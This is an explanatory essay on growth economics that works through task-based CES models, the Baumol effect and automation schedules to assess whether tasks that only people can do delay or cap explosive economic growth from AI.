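# Hard-to-Automate Work: Does It Delay or Block Explosive Economic Growth from AI?

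## Tasks, bottlenecks and the meaning of explosive growth

Artificial intelligence can raise economic output by automating work that people do now, but how far depends on the work that remains. If a few essential tasks still need people, and people improve at them slowly, those tasks can limit growth across the whole economy even after machines do everything else almost for free. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the three years after the launch of ChatGPT, they published forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade, according to Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

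One side starts from the historical record, in which US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what the computer should work on. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, agrees. On the other side, the blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, mostly because he expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026),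 in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to bottleneck tasks. These are essential tasks whose slow progress limits total output, and many economists call them "weak links".

Hard-to-automate work could affect growth in three ways. It could cause a delay, with growth staying near its usual pace until machines take over the last important tasks, then becoming much faster. It could allow a temporary burst, with growth surging during automation and then falling back. Or it could limit growth permanently, because machines never take over some essential tasks. Jones is closer to the first view than his reputation among AI optimists suggests. He thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, and argues that weak links delay the large gains.

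### Production as a set of tasks

A small bakery makes bread in three steps. A machine mixes the dough, a baker shapes the loaves by hand, and an oven bakes them. Each step is a task, meaning a step in production that people or machines can perform. If the bakery buys a second mixer and oven but keeps one baker, it sells hardly any more bread. Longer mixing may make the dough easier to shape, but it can't fully replace shaping. Economists call such tasks complements. Tasks are substitutes when plenty of one can make up for a lack of another.

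The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two tasks changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and mixing becomes 10% cheaper relative to shaping, the bakery will use about 5% more mixing for each unit of shaping. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements and all are essential, whereas when it is above 1, the bakery could in principle do without any one of them.

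The standard way to apply this to a whole economy is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write it as

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma} < 0$$

Here $Y$ is output, $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done, and $A$ is general productivity. The integral adds up over a very large number of tasks, indexed from 0 to 1. The substitution parameter ρ expresses σ on another scale, and a more negative ρ means harder substitution. The negative exponent produces the bottleneck. With ρ = −1, a task done 1,000 times contributes 1/1,000 to the sum, while a task done once contributes 1. Abundant tasks therefore add almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce ones determine the total.

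Cost shares show what different values of σ mean in practice. A task's cost share is the part of total spending that goes to it. Suppose that mixing, shaping and baking each start with a third of the bakery's costs, and that progress in machinery then gives the bakery ten times as much mixing and baking for each unit of shaping. The formula gives these results:

| σ | ρ | Cost share of hand shaping afterwards |
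|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 99% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 83% |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 61% |

At σ = 1, a special case known as Cobb-Douglas, the share would have stayed at a third.

This rise in the cost share of slow-improving activities is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming is the usual example: its productivity rose quickly, food became cheap, and agriculture's share of the economy fell towards zero while that of many services rose. The effect matters for growth because total output grows at the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares. If mixing and baking expand by 10% a year and shaping by 1%, the bakery's output at first grows by 7% a year. After about 27 years, the machine-made steps are ten times ahead of shaping, and growth has dropped to 2.5% if σ is 0.5, or to 1.1% if σ is 0.3. Growth slows even though the machines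 keep improving at the same rate, because they account for a shrinking share of the cost of a loaf.

### Substitution within a task and between tasks

So far the baker has shaped the loaves himself. Suppose someone now builds a machine that shapes them as well as he does. For that task, machine and baker are close to perfect substitutes, and the bakery will use whichever is cheaper. But a loaf still needs mixing, shaping and baking, so one task is no easier to substitute for another than before, and σ is unchanged.

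Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build both properties into one model. Output within task $i$ is $\psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$, where $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the machines and workers on the task and the ψ terms are their productivities. Because the two terms are added, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, is below 1. A firm automates a task when the machine's productivity relative to its rental cost exceeds the worker's productivity relative to the wage.

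Much of the confusion in this debate comes from merging these two kinds of substitution. An AI system that writes code as well as an engineer is evidence about substitution within a task, but not about the value of σ. Nor can an estimate of σ be used to work out whether a machine can shape loaves. AI could match engineers at coding even if σ is 0.3.

There is a further trap, because economists also speak of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the economy as a whole. That number mixes the other two. When wages rise, firms can move tasks from people to machines, so capital and labour replace each other more easily than tasks do. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital–labour elasticity as an upper bound on σ. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the letter ρ for the capital–labour version, and they find that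 growth accelerates dramatically once capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour. Read carelessly, this contradicts models in which σ stays far below 1. It doesn't. Write β for the automated share, the fraction of all tasks done by machines. If machines and workers spread evenly over their own tasks, the CES function becomes

$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

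When ρ is negative and β is below 1, adding machines makes the first term vanish, and output approaches a ceiling set by the human tasks. This ceiling disappears only when β reaches 1 (full automation). The human term then drops out and output is $Y = AK$, proportional to the number of machines. Capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour in the aggregate, even though σ between tasks has not changed.

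### Level effects, explosive growth and singularities

A better oven that raises the bakery's output by 10% has a level effect, meaning a one-time rise that speeds up growth only while it is happening. If the rise takes five years, growth is about two percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its earlier rate. Growth stays higher only if gains like this keep coming.

Explosive growth conventionally means growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses this definition. Output doubles in 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) tightens the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster does not count.

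The threshold for explosive growth depends on how fast output grows, not how long the growth lasts, so a large enough level effect can cross it. Five years of 30% growth would multiply output by 3.7. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth is that automating a large part of the economy within a short window could raise output fast enough to qualify, even if the surge did not last. Showing that growth would stay explosive requires a different argument.

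Singularity is a stronger term. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Only Type II is a singularity in the sense used here. It can arise when a quantity's growth rate rises with its level. If the growth rate of $A$ equals $A^{\varphi}$, with φ above zero, $A$ becomes infinite after $1/(\varphi A_0^{\varphi})$ years, where $A_0$ is its starting value. With φ = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, that takes 50 years, and growth reaches 10% only in year 40 and passes 30% around year 47. Davidson lists infinite output among the objections to models of this kind. The objection is fair, and such a model probably stops being a good guide some time before its singularity date.

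### Why full automation raises growth

Growth theorists expect explosive growth once machines can do everything because investment can multiply machines but can no longer multiply people. On Davidson's account, for most of history higher output fed a larger population, which had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth sped up over the millennia. Around 1880 richer families began to have fewer children, which ended this feedback loop, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate. Machines that perform every task would restore the loop, since an economy could then spend its output on building more machines to do the work.

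Trammell and Korinek give a plain interpretation of $A$ in the fully automated economy: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Aghion and colleagues derive the growth rate of such an economy as

$$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, $s$ is the share of output invested and $\delta$ is the rate at which machines wear out. Because $A$ itself keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

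The formula also shows that full automation and 30% growth need not arrive together. Take an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its machines a year to wear, and improves $A$ by 2% a year. If a machine yields output worth 40% of its cost each year, the economy grows by 5% a year. Growth of 30% requires a yield of 165%, which takes about 70 years to reach at 2% improvement a year, unless machines also speed up research. The timing therefore depends heavily on the cost of a machine that can replace a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. They calculate that, at that price, investing about a fifth of output is enough for growth above 30% without any technological progress. The estimate covers only computing, so it seems too low for tasks that need a robot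 body.

Land, like labour, is an input that investment cannot multiply. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that land must eventually stop growth if it is a strict complement to everything else, but they think such a limit is far off. In their milder Cobb-Douglas case, where land's share of income is 5%, full automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold.

### Where the question came from

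Hanson (1998), then an economist at Berkeley, announced a first formal analysis, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, by email in September 1998. Later writers cite the 2001 version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It already distinguishes the two kinds of substitution: computers replace people within a job, while each job makes the others more valuable. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years, world output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and by 45% a year after it, doubling every 18 months.

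Hanson also asked what happens if customers insist on a human for some services. When he let human labour keep a weight of 0.05 in production, down from 0.25 before machine intelligence, the doubling time lengthened from 18 months to 27. That is still growth of about 31% a year, so in his model work reserved for people slows the explosion and does not stop it. The result depends on his choice of a Cobb-Douglas function, with σ equal to 1. (Hanson does call jobs complements, but he means only that doing one well raises the value of the others, a weaker condition than σ below 1.)

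In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira published a Cobb-Douglas model of automation, which implied that growth should rise as machines take over more tasks. But automation has gone on for two centuries, and US growth was steady for most of the 20th. Partly because of this mismatch, Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1, which combined automation with the Baumol effect. In their model, automation raises machines' share of income while the falling price of what machines make lowers it, and these effects can roughly offset each other for a long time. Setting σ below 1 also overturns Hanson's result about human-only work. Partial automation no longer makes growth explode, however productive the machines become, because scarce labour limits growth. In this version of the model, growth explodes only when machines perform every task.

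## How far output can rise while some tasks still need people

As long as people still do some of the tasks, total output has a ceiling, however productive machines become at the rest. Jones and Tonetti have published one formula for this ceiling, and Erdil and Besiroglu have published another. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold under Jones and Tonetti's formula and at most a hundredfold under Erdil and Besiroglu's. Both formulas follow correctly from the same production function, but they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the workers whose tasks the machines take.

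### Deriving the ceiling

Imagine that the bakery's work consists of ten equally important steps, with one worker on each. Machines then take over nine of them. More generally, let people keep a fraction $f$ of all tasks. If $X_m$ is the amount of each machine task and $X_h$ the amount of each human task, the CES function becomes

$$Y = A\left[(1-f)X_m^{\rho} + fX_h^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Since ρ is negative, unlimited machine output makes the machine tasks drop out of the sum:

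$$Y = A f^{1/\rho} X_h$$

Output is now proportional to the amount of each human task. If people keep doing as much of each remaining task as before, automation multiplies output by $f^{1/\rho}$. In the bakery, where $f$ = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises tenfold.

The fraction of tasks left to people is hard to observe, so Jones and Tonetti work with cost shares, which they can take from national accounts. In a competitive market, a task's cost share equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Unlimited productivity on tasks with a combined cost share of $s$ therefore removes a fraction $s$ of the sum and leaves $1-s$. Raising what is left to the power $1/\rho$ gives the gain:

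$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The exponent σ/(1 − σ) equals −1/ρ. When the cost share $s$ is small, the gain is roughly $s$ times σ/(1 − σ), so at σ = 0.5 the gain is roughly $s$. As σ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), unlimited productivity at a single task would make output infinite. Infinitely good machines must produce infinite wealth only if σ is at least 1.

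### Software and cognitive work

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Their formula gives these rises in GDP if machines do all of that work with unlimited productivity:

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (one third of GDP) |
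|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% (3.4-fold) |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula comes to 19%.)

In a talk in May 2026, Jones told Stanford alumni that infinite software would make the economy just 2% richer. That figure is for σ = 0.5. At 0.3, the baseline in his paper with Tonetti, the gain is under 1%. The choice of σ hardly matters for software, since even a 6% gain is only about three years of ordinary growth. But for cognitive work, the same machines either raise GDP by a fifth or more than triple it, depending on σ.

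When σ is low, automating much of the economy can raise GDP only modestly. Conversable Economist reports a more recent calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor reports for Jones's model. At σ = 0.5, automating the same half of the economy would double GDP.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* uses the simpler expression 1/(1 − s), which is Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ fixed at 0.5. If cognitive work is 30% of GDP (s = 0.3), output can rise by at most a little over 40%. If that took a decade, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, so even this limited rise could be far outside recent experience.

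The software example supports only a narrow conclusion, because the 2% is what the economy now spends on software for the tasks that software now does. If unlimited code also did accounting or planned deliveries, $s$ would include those tasks too, and the gain would be larger. The formula also assumes that nothing else changes. Windows on Theory points out that AI could discover ideas that make the remaining industries more productive, which would raise the ceiling.

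### Where the freed workers go

Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that the amount of each remaining task doesn't change. In the bakery, one worker still does the tenth step and the other nine no longer work. But output is now proportional to how much of the tenth step gets done, so moving those nine workers to it would raise output a lot.

Erdil and Besiroglu send them there. In their model, the economy has a fixed stock of inputs, which it first spreads evenly over all tasks. After automation, it moves the whole stock to the fraction $f$ that machines cannot do cheaply, so each of those tasks gets $1/f$ times its former input. Multiplying the earlier gain of $f^{1/\rho}$ by $1/f$ gives their formula:

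$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = f^{(1-\rho)/\rho} = \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

From an even start, the cost share of the automated tasks is $s = 1-f$, and the formulas differ by exactly the factor $1/f$. In the bakery that factor is ten. Unlimited output on nine steps raises production tenfold, because at σ = 0.5 abundance in those steps partly makes up for scarcity in the last. Ten workers on the last step instead of one raise it tenfold again. The table shows both versions when people keep a tenth of the tasks:

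| σ | Remaining tasks keep their old input | All inputs move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

With σ at zero, no amount of one task can make up for a lack of another, and the whole gain in the right-hand column comes from moving inputs. This makes Erdil and Besiroglu's result more robust than they claim in one respect. By their own formula, when $f$ is 0.1, output can still rise 32-fold at ρ = −2 and at least tenfold however negative ρ becomes, although they suggest that values of ρ below about −2 would block massive increases. A larger $f$ could lower the gain, and they admit to having little information about $f$. They see no obvious reason, for instance, why it should be below 25%. At 25%, with ρ = −1, the gain falls from 100-fold to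 16-fold.

A tenfold gain can therefore come from two different sets of assumptions. Windows on Theory derives its limit of $1/f$ from a formula with σ = 0.5 and no movement of workers. But its explanation describes a worker who loses 90% of her tasks to machines and can then do ten times as much of what is left. Here her time moves to the remaining tasks, and the gain doesn't depend on σ. If her time moved and σ were also 0.5, the gain would be a hundredfold.

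Jones and Tonetti derive the same formula as Erdil and Besiroglu when they let workers move to the tasks that machines have not taken. Labour's productivity then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)), where β is the automated share and 1 − β is $f$. They hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed only in their examples of what unlimited automation would do. If 5% of tasks always need people, they put the gain from automating the other 95% at 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. The gain would be 72-fold if everyone who once did the other tasks had moved to the last 5%.

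### How far workers can move

Neither paper measures how easily workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, so the true ceiling lies between the two formulas. The gap between them is small for small changes. For example, automating software at σ = 0.5 raises GDP by 2% if the programmers do no other work afterwards, and by about 4% if all the resources now spent on software move to other tasks. The movement of workers matters most when nearly all tasks are automated, because a large workforce then has only a few tasks left to move into.

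The cognitive-work example lies between these extremes, and it shows that moving people is not enough. Suppose that cognitive labour, manual labour and capital each account for a third of the economy's costs, that half of all workers do cognitive jobs, and that all of them become as good at manual work as the people already doing it. The amount of manual labour doubles. GDP then rises by 48% at σ = 0.3, compared with 19% if nobody moved, and by 100% at σ = 0.5, compared with 50%. If the buildings, machinery and land used in the remaining tasks doubled too, GDP would grow 2.4-fold and threefold respectively. But adding buildings and machinery takes years of investment, and the amount of land is fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately leave open what their inputs are, which makes the model general but makes this difficulty easy to miss. Their hundredfold gain requires office buildings to be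 moved into the remaining tasks as easily as office workers.

People can't always move easily between jobs either. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. A former accountant could perhaps train as a night carer within months, but becoming an electrician takes years, and professional football leagues don't need ten times as many players. It is therefore reasonable to assume fixed inputs for the first years after a wave of automation. Over a generation, as young people choose different careers, reality should move much closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's version.

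Historical data give this some support, though only through a model. Jones and Tonetti calculate that labour-augmenting productivity, which has the same effect as adding workers, grew by 2.3% a year in US business between 1950 and 2023, and estimate that the fraction of tasks left to people shrank by 1.7% a year. If workers moved freely between tasks, this shrinkage alone would have raised labour-augmenting productivity by 2.4% a year at σ = 0.3, with 1.7 points coming from more workers on each remaining task and 0.7 from having fewer scarce tasks. Automation with free movement can therefore account for all of the measured growth. The calculation assumes that workers moved rather than testing it, but it would be odd to accept that assumption for the past seventy years and then assume that nobody will move in future.

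It also shows why the factor $1/f$ overstates the gains still to come. The factor is measured from a time when people did every task, so much of the gain from moving people to the remaining tasks is already in today's GDP. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already performed 81% of tasks in US business by 2023, and people the other 19%. If the human fraction fell to 5%, each remaining task would get 3.8 times as many workers as now, rather than the twenty times that $1/f$ gives.

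### Machines with limited productivity

Both formulas assume that machines can produce unlimited output on the tasks they take over. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that this assumption overstates the possible rise in output when few tasks still need people. If AI adds nine times the former input to each automated task, even full automation gives every task only ten times its former input, so output can rise at most tenfold.

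Partial automation runs into the same limit. Let machines supply λ times the former input on each automated task. With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the tasks left to people, output rises by these factors:

| λ | Remaining tasks keep their old input | All workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

When λ is 10, meaning that machines supply ten times the former input, automating more tasks hardly helps. If people keep only 1% of the tasks and all workers move to those, unlimited machines could raise output as much as 10,000-fold. With λ at 10, output still rises only about tenfold, because the automated tasks now limit it.

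The assumption of unlimited machine productivity distorts Jones and Tonetti's examples much less. Machines that did ten times as much cognitive work as people do now would raise GDP by 19% at σ = 0.3, the same as unlimited machines to the nearest percent. At σ = 0.5, they would raise it by 43% instead of 50%. When the remaining tasks are large and nobody moves into them, those tasks limit output long before the supply of machine work does. Unlimited productivity matters for very large gains, which require few remaining tasks, workers who can move into them, and an enormous supply of machine work.

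That supply builds up gradually after a task is automated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine when it becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gains come later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US business improved at least 3.6% a year faster than people. At exactly that pace, a machine takes 64 years to gain a tenfold lead over the worker. In the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5% a year, it takes 24 years.

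AI may be much faster than either. According to Windows on Theory, the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold or more within a year of a system first reaching it. For cognitive tasks, λ could then reach the hundreds soon after automation, if the hardware exists. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Manufacturers have to build many times that capacity before machine labour is abundant enough for these ceilings to apply. For physical tasks they also have to build robots, and the cost of making those may not fall nearly as fast as the price of computation.

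## Why the last tasks to be automated add the most growth

Large gains do not guarantee fast growth, because they can take a long time to arrive. A 100-fold rise in output spread evenly over a century is growth of 4.7% a year, which is well above today's rate but far from explosive. For growth to stay above 30% a year, the same rise would have to happen within about 18 years. Someone who expects slow automation can therefore accept a very high ceiling on output and still doubt that growth will explode.

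Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection more compelling than most, but they think the problem it describes is unlikely to block explosive growth. The objection is that some tasks may take far more computing power and data to automate than others. Machines might take over the easy tasks soon but need decades to reach the hard ones, such as physical work that requires general-purpose robots. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of about 12% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive.

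They doubt that the wait would be so long. They think full automation could plausibly need at most around ten orders of magnitude more training computation than AI needs to first visibly affect the economy, and they expect more hardware and better chips and software to close that gap within 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They also argue that if tasks are complements and machines take over an equal number each year, growth starts slowly and becomes extremely fast at the end. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper for general readers, uses this second argument for the case in which automation takes longer than forty years. But the summary also counts a process lasting a century or more among the strongest arguments against explosive growth, and the strength of that objection depends largely on whether growth would really surge at the end.

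### Equal savings from a shrinking total

Suppose that a batch of bread takes 100 steps, that the baker spends an hour on each, and that no step can make up for another (σ = 0). A machine does a step in a hundredth of the time, or 36 seconds, and an hour of machine time costs the same as an hour of the baker's. The first machine cuts the time for a batch from 100 hours to 99.01, so the bakery can make 1% more bread for the same cost. With 99 machines, a batch takes 1.99 hours, including an hour for the one remaining manual step. The last machine cuts this to one hour, which nearly doubles production.

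Every machine saves the same 59.4 minutes, but the last one adds the most growth because it takes those minutes off a much smaller total. The hundredth step is no different from the others, and automating it first would have added 1%. The large final gain is due to all the machines together, since each one makes the next more valuable.

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a programmer can split half of a program among many processors, the program runs at most twice as fast. Splitting 90% of it makes it at most ten times as fast, and splitting 99% at most a hundred times. People discussing Hanson's model of machine intelligence online had earlier made an informal version of the growth argument, using the same comparison. They argued that the whole process stays near human speed while humans still do some of the work, and that growth can jump to machine speed once machines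 do all of it.

### A hundredfold gain over a century

A chart in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper compares several values of the substitution parameter ρ, from moderate complementarity (ρ = −0.5, or σ = 2/3) to extreme complementarity (ρ = −5, or σ = 1/6). In every case full automation raises output 100-fold, but the growth comes later when ρ is more negative.

A simple case puts numbers on this. Machines are 100 times as productive as people, inputs move freely between tasks, and machines take over 1% of all tasks each year for a century. The economy has a fixed stock of inputs, which it divides between human and automated tasks. Output, starting from 1, is then

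$$Y = \left(1-\beta+\beta\cdot 100^{\,\sigma-1}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where β is the automated share. When σ is 0.5, a human task counts in full inside the brackets and an automated task counts for a tenth. The bracket therefore falls by 0.009 every year. In the first year it goes from 1 to 0.991, a fall of under 1%, and in the last year from 0.109 to 0.1, a fall of over 8%. Raising these to the power −2 gives growth of 1.8% in the first year and 19% in the last. The table gives the same calculation for other values of σ. These figures come from applying the formula, and none of them appears in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper.

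| σ | Growth in year 1 | Output after 50 years | Output after 90 years | Growth in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 10-fold | 63-fold | 4.7% |
| 2/3 | 2.4% | 4.5-fold | 39-fold | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 3.3-fold | 28-fold | 19% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 2.5-fold | 17-fold | 36% |
| 1/6 | 1.2% | 2.2-fold | 13-fold | 57% |

All five economies reach the same final output, because under full automation no task is scarcer than another and σ no longer matters. Total growth is therefore fixed, so if harder substitution slows growth in the early decades, growth must be faster later. At σ = 1/6, output rises 13-fold in the first ninety years and almost eightfold in the last ten.

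Complementarity between tasks produces this pattern. At σ = 1, every block of tasks adds the same 4.7% to output, whenever it is automated. If tasks were good substitutes, with σ = 2, the pattern would reverse. Output would almost double in the first year and grow by 1% in the last, because the economy could shift its spending to whatever the first machines made.

The Baumol effect contributes to the late surge as well as the delay before it. The rising cost share of human tasks holds growth down for decades, but it also increases the gain from automating the tasks that remain. At the start, 1% of tasks accounts for 1% of costs, but at σ = 1/6 the last 1% accounts for 32% just before automation is complete. A low value of σ is therefore good evidence against an early acceleration but weak evidence against an eventual one.

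After year 100, growth in this example drops to zero because the stock of inputs is fixed and the machines never improve. Automation raises the level of output, at a very uneven pace, but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. A real economy could also build more machines, which is a separate source of growth. The example also assumes that each machine has its full advantage from its first day, which makes every step more abrupt than it would be if machines overtook people gradually.

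### Whether the surge is large enough

In two of the table's scenarios, σ = 0.5 and σ = 2/3, growth accelerates throughout the century but never reaches 30%. Even at σ = 0.3 it passes 30% only in the final year, and at σ = 1/6 only in the last two years. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that, if full automation is possible at all, it is difficult to construct a scenario without explosive growth, but the two scenarios that stay below 30% don't look far-fetched.

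This result is sensitive to how productive the machines are. If they were 1,000 times as productive as people instead of 100 times, first-year growth at σ = 0.5 would rise only from 1.8% to 2%, but final-year growth would rise from 19% to 71%. The dividing line at σ = 0.5 is a machine about 225 times as productive as a person. That would be hard for robots to reach, but perhaps not for software. It would be almost impossible to tell from the first years of automation which side of the line an economy was on.

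The pace of automation matters just as much. If machines take over all tasks in 40 years, the slow end of what Erdil and Besiroglu expect, they take over 2.5% of tasks each year, and growth would be 12% a year if it were perfectly steady. At σ = 0.5, growth starts at 4.7%, passes 30% three years before the end and reaches 50% in the final year. At σ = 1/6, it starts at 3% and output multiplies by 2.5 in the final year. Their two replies are therefore much stronger together. With most values of σ below 2/3, back-loaded gains over 40 years would pass the threshold for explosive growth. Evenly spread gains over 40 years would not, and neither would back-loaded gains over a century for a middling σ.

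The surge also requires nearly complete automation. The blog Cold Takes, which expects AI to transform the economy, concedes that automating almost everything could be very different from automating everything, and that any tasks left to people would have to be a small, limited set. In the century-long example at σ = 0.3, when machines do 95% of tasks, output is 32 times its starting level and growing 16% a year. Automating the last 5% triples output again, and the only year of explosive growth occurs during this stage. Jones's argument that weak links delay the large gains describes the same curve as Erdil and Besiroglu's, since he also thinks faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of those links.

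Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report simulations that seem to contradict this. In GATE, a model that links investment in AI to automation and growth, annual growth may exceed 20% when machines can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when they can do roughly 50 to 70%. Tasks in GATE are complements too, with ρ at −0.65 (σ of about 0.6). Much of the difference comes from how quickly tasks are automated. By the simple formula with unlimited machines and freely moving labour, automating 30% of tasks at that σ raises output about 2.5-fold, which is enough for five years of 20% growth if all those tasks are automated within the five years. Growth can therefore be very fast long before the last tasks are automated, if the early ones are automated quickly enough. In GATE's default run, the early tasks are automated from the first years of the simulation, and Potlogea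 and Ho themselves call its early growth figures far too aggressive to be plausible. When they add several frictions, including the assumption that workers never move between tasks, growth is 12% when machines can do 40% of tasks.

### An equal number each year, or an equal proportion

The examples so far assume that machines take over the same number of tasks every year until none remain. Erdil and Besiroglu use this schedule as an illustration and do not argue for it. In their version, machines take over 1% a year of the tasks that people could do in 2020. The choice of schedule matters more than σ.

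The automation rate, $x$, is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti define it as

$$x = \frac{\dot\beta}{1-\beta}$$

where $\dot\beta$ is the yearly increase in the automated share. With unlimited machines and freely moving labour, the earlier formula for output, $(1/(1-\beta))^{1/(1-\sigma)}$, gives a growth rate of

$$g_Y = \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

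At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year therefore requires machines to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining tasks every year.

If the same number of tasks is automated each year, $x$ rises because those tasks are a growing share of the ones that remain. One percent of all tasks is 1% of the remaining tasks when people do everything, 10% when people do a tenth, and half when people do 2%. At σ = 0.3, growth starts at 1.4% a year, doubles to 2.9% when half the tasks are left, reaches 14% when a tenth are left, and passes 30% when about 5% are left, after which it rises without limit.

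If machines instead take over a constant proportion of the remaining tasks each year, say 2%, then $x$ is constant and so is growth, at 2.9% a year for σ = 0.3. Growth is the same when people do half of all tasks as when they do one in a thousand, so it does not surge as the last tasks are automated. The remaining tasks become very valuable, just as before, but machines take over fewer of them each year, and the two effects cancel exactly.

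The two schedules can look alike for a long time. Starting from the 19% of tasks that people still do on Jones and Tonetti's estimate, and from the automation rate of about 2% a year that they measure since 1950, the formula gives these paths at σ = 0.3:

| Years from the start | Tasks left (equal proportion) | Growth (equal proportion) | Tasks left (equal number) | Growth (equal number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
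| 0 | 19% | 2.9% | 19% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 2.9% | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| 25 | 11.5% | 2.9% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 40 | 8.5% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 14% |
| 45 | 7.7% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 29% |
| 50 | 7.0% | 2.9% | none | no limit |

This, too, is arithmetic from the formula, not a forecast by Jones and Tonetti, whose model lets the automation rate change. After ten years, the share of tasks left to people differs between the two economies by less than half a percentage point, too little for any existing method to measure, but after 45 years one economy is growing ten times as fast as the other.

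Output becomes infinite in year 50 because machine productivity is assumed to be unlimited. Under that assumption, harder substitution also makes growth slower at every date before full automation, because $x/(1-\sigma)$ is smaller when σ is smaller. In the hundredfold example, harder substitution made growth faster in the last years. The results differ because only the hundredfold example fixes the total gain. Only part of Erdil and Besiroglu's claim is therefore robust. Growth comes late whenever tasks are complements and are automated at an even pace, but harder substitution makes growth faster in the last years only if the total gain is finite and the same for every σ.

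Limited machines make the equal-proportion case worse. If machines are again 100 times as productive as people, σ is 0.5, and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, growth begins at 3.6% a year, then falls to 1.9% when a tenth of the tasks are left and 0.3% when 1% are left. Most of the gain now comes early. Only the schedule has changed, since the same production function gave 19% growth in the final year of the century-long example. Growth would stay steady on this schedule only if machines kept improving at the tasks they already do.

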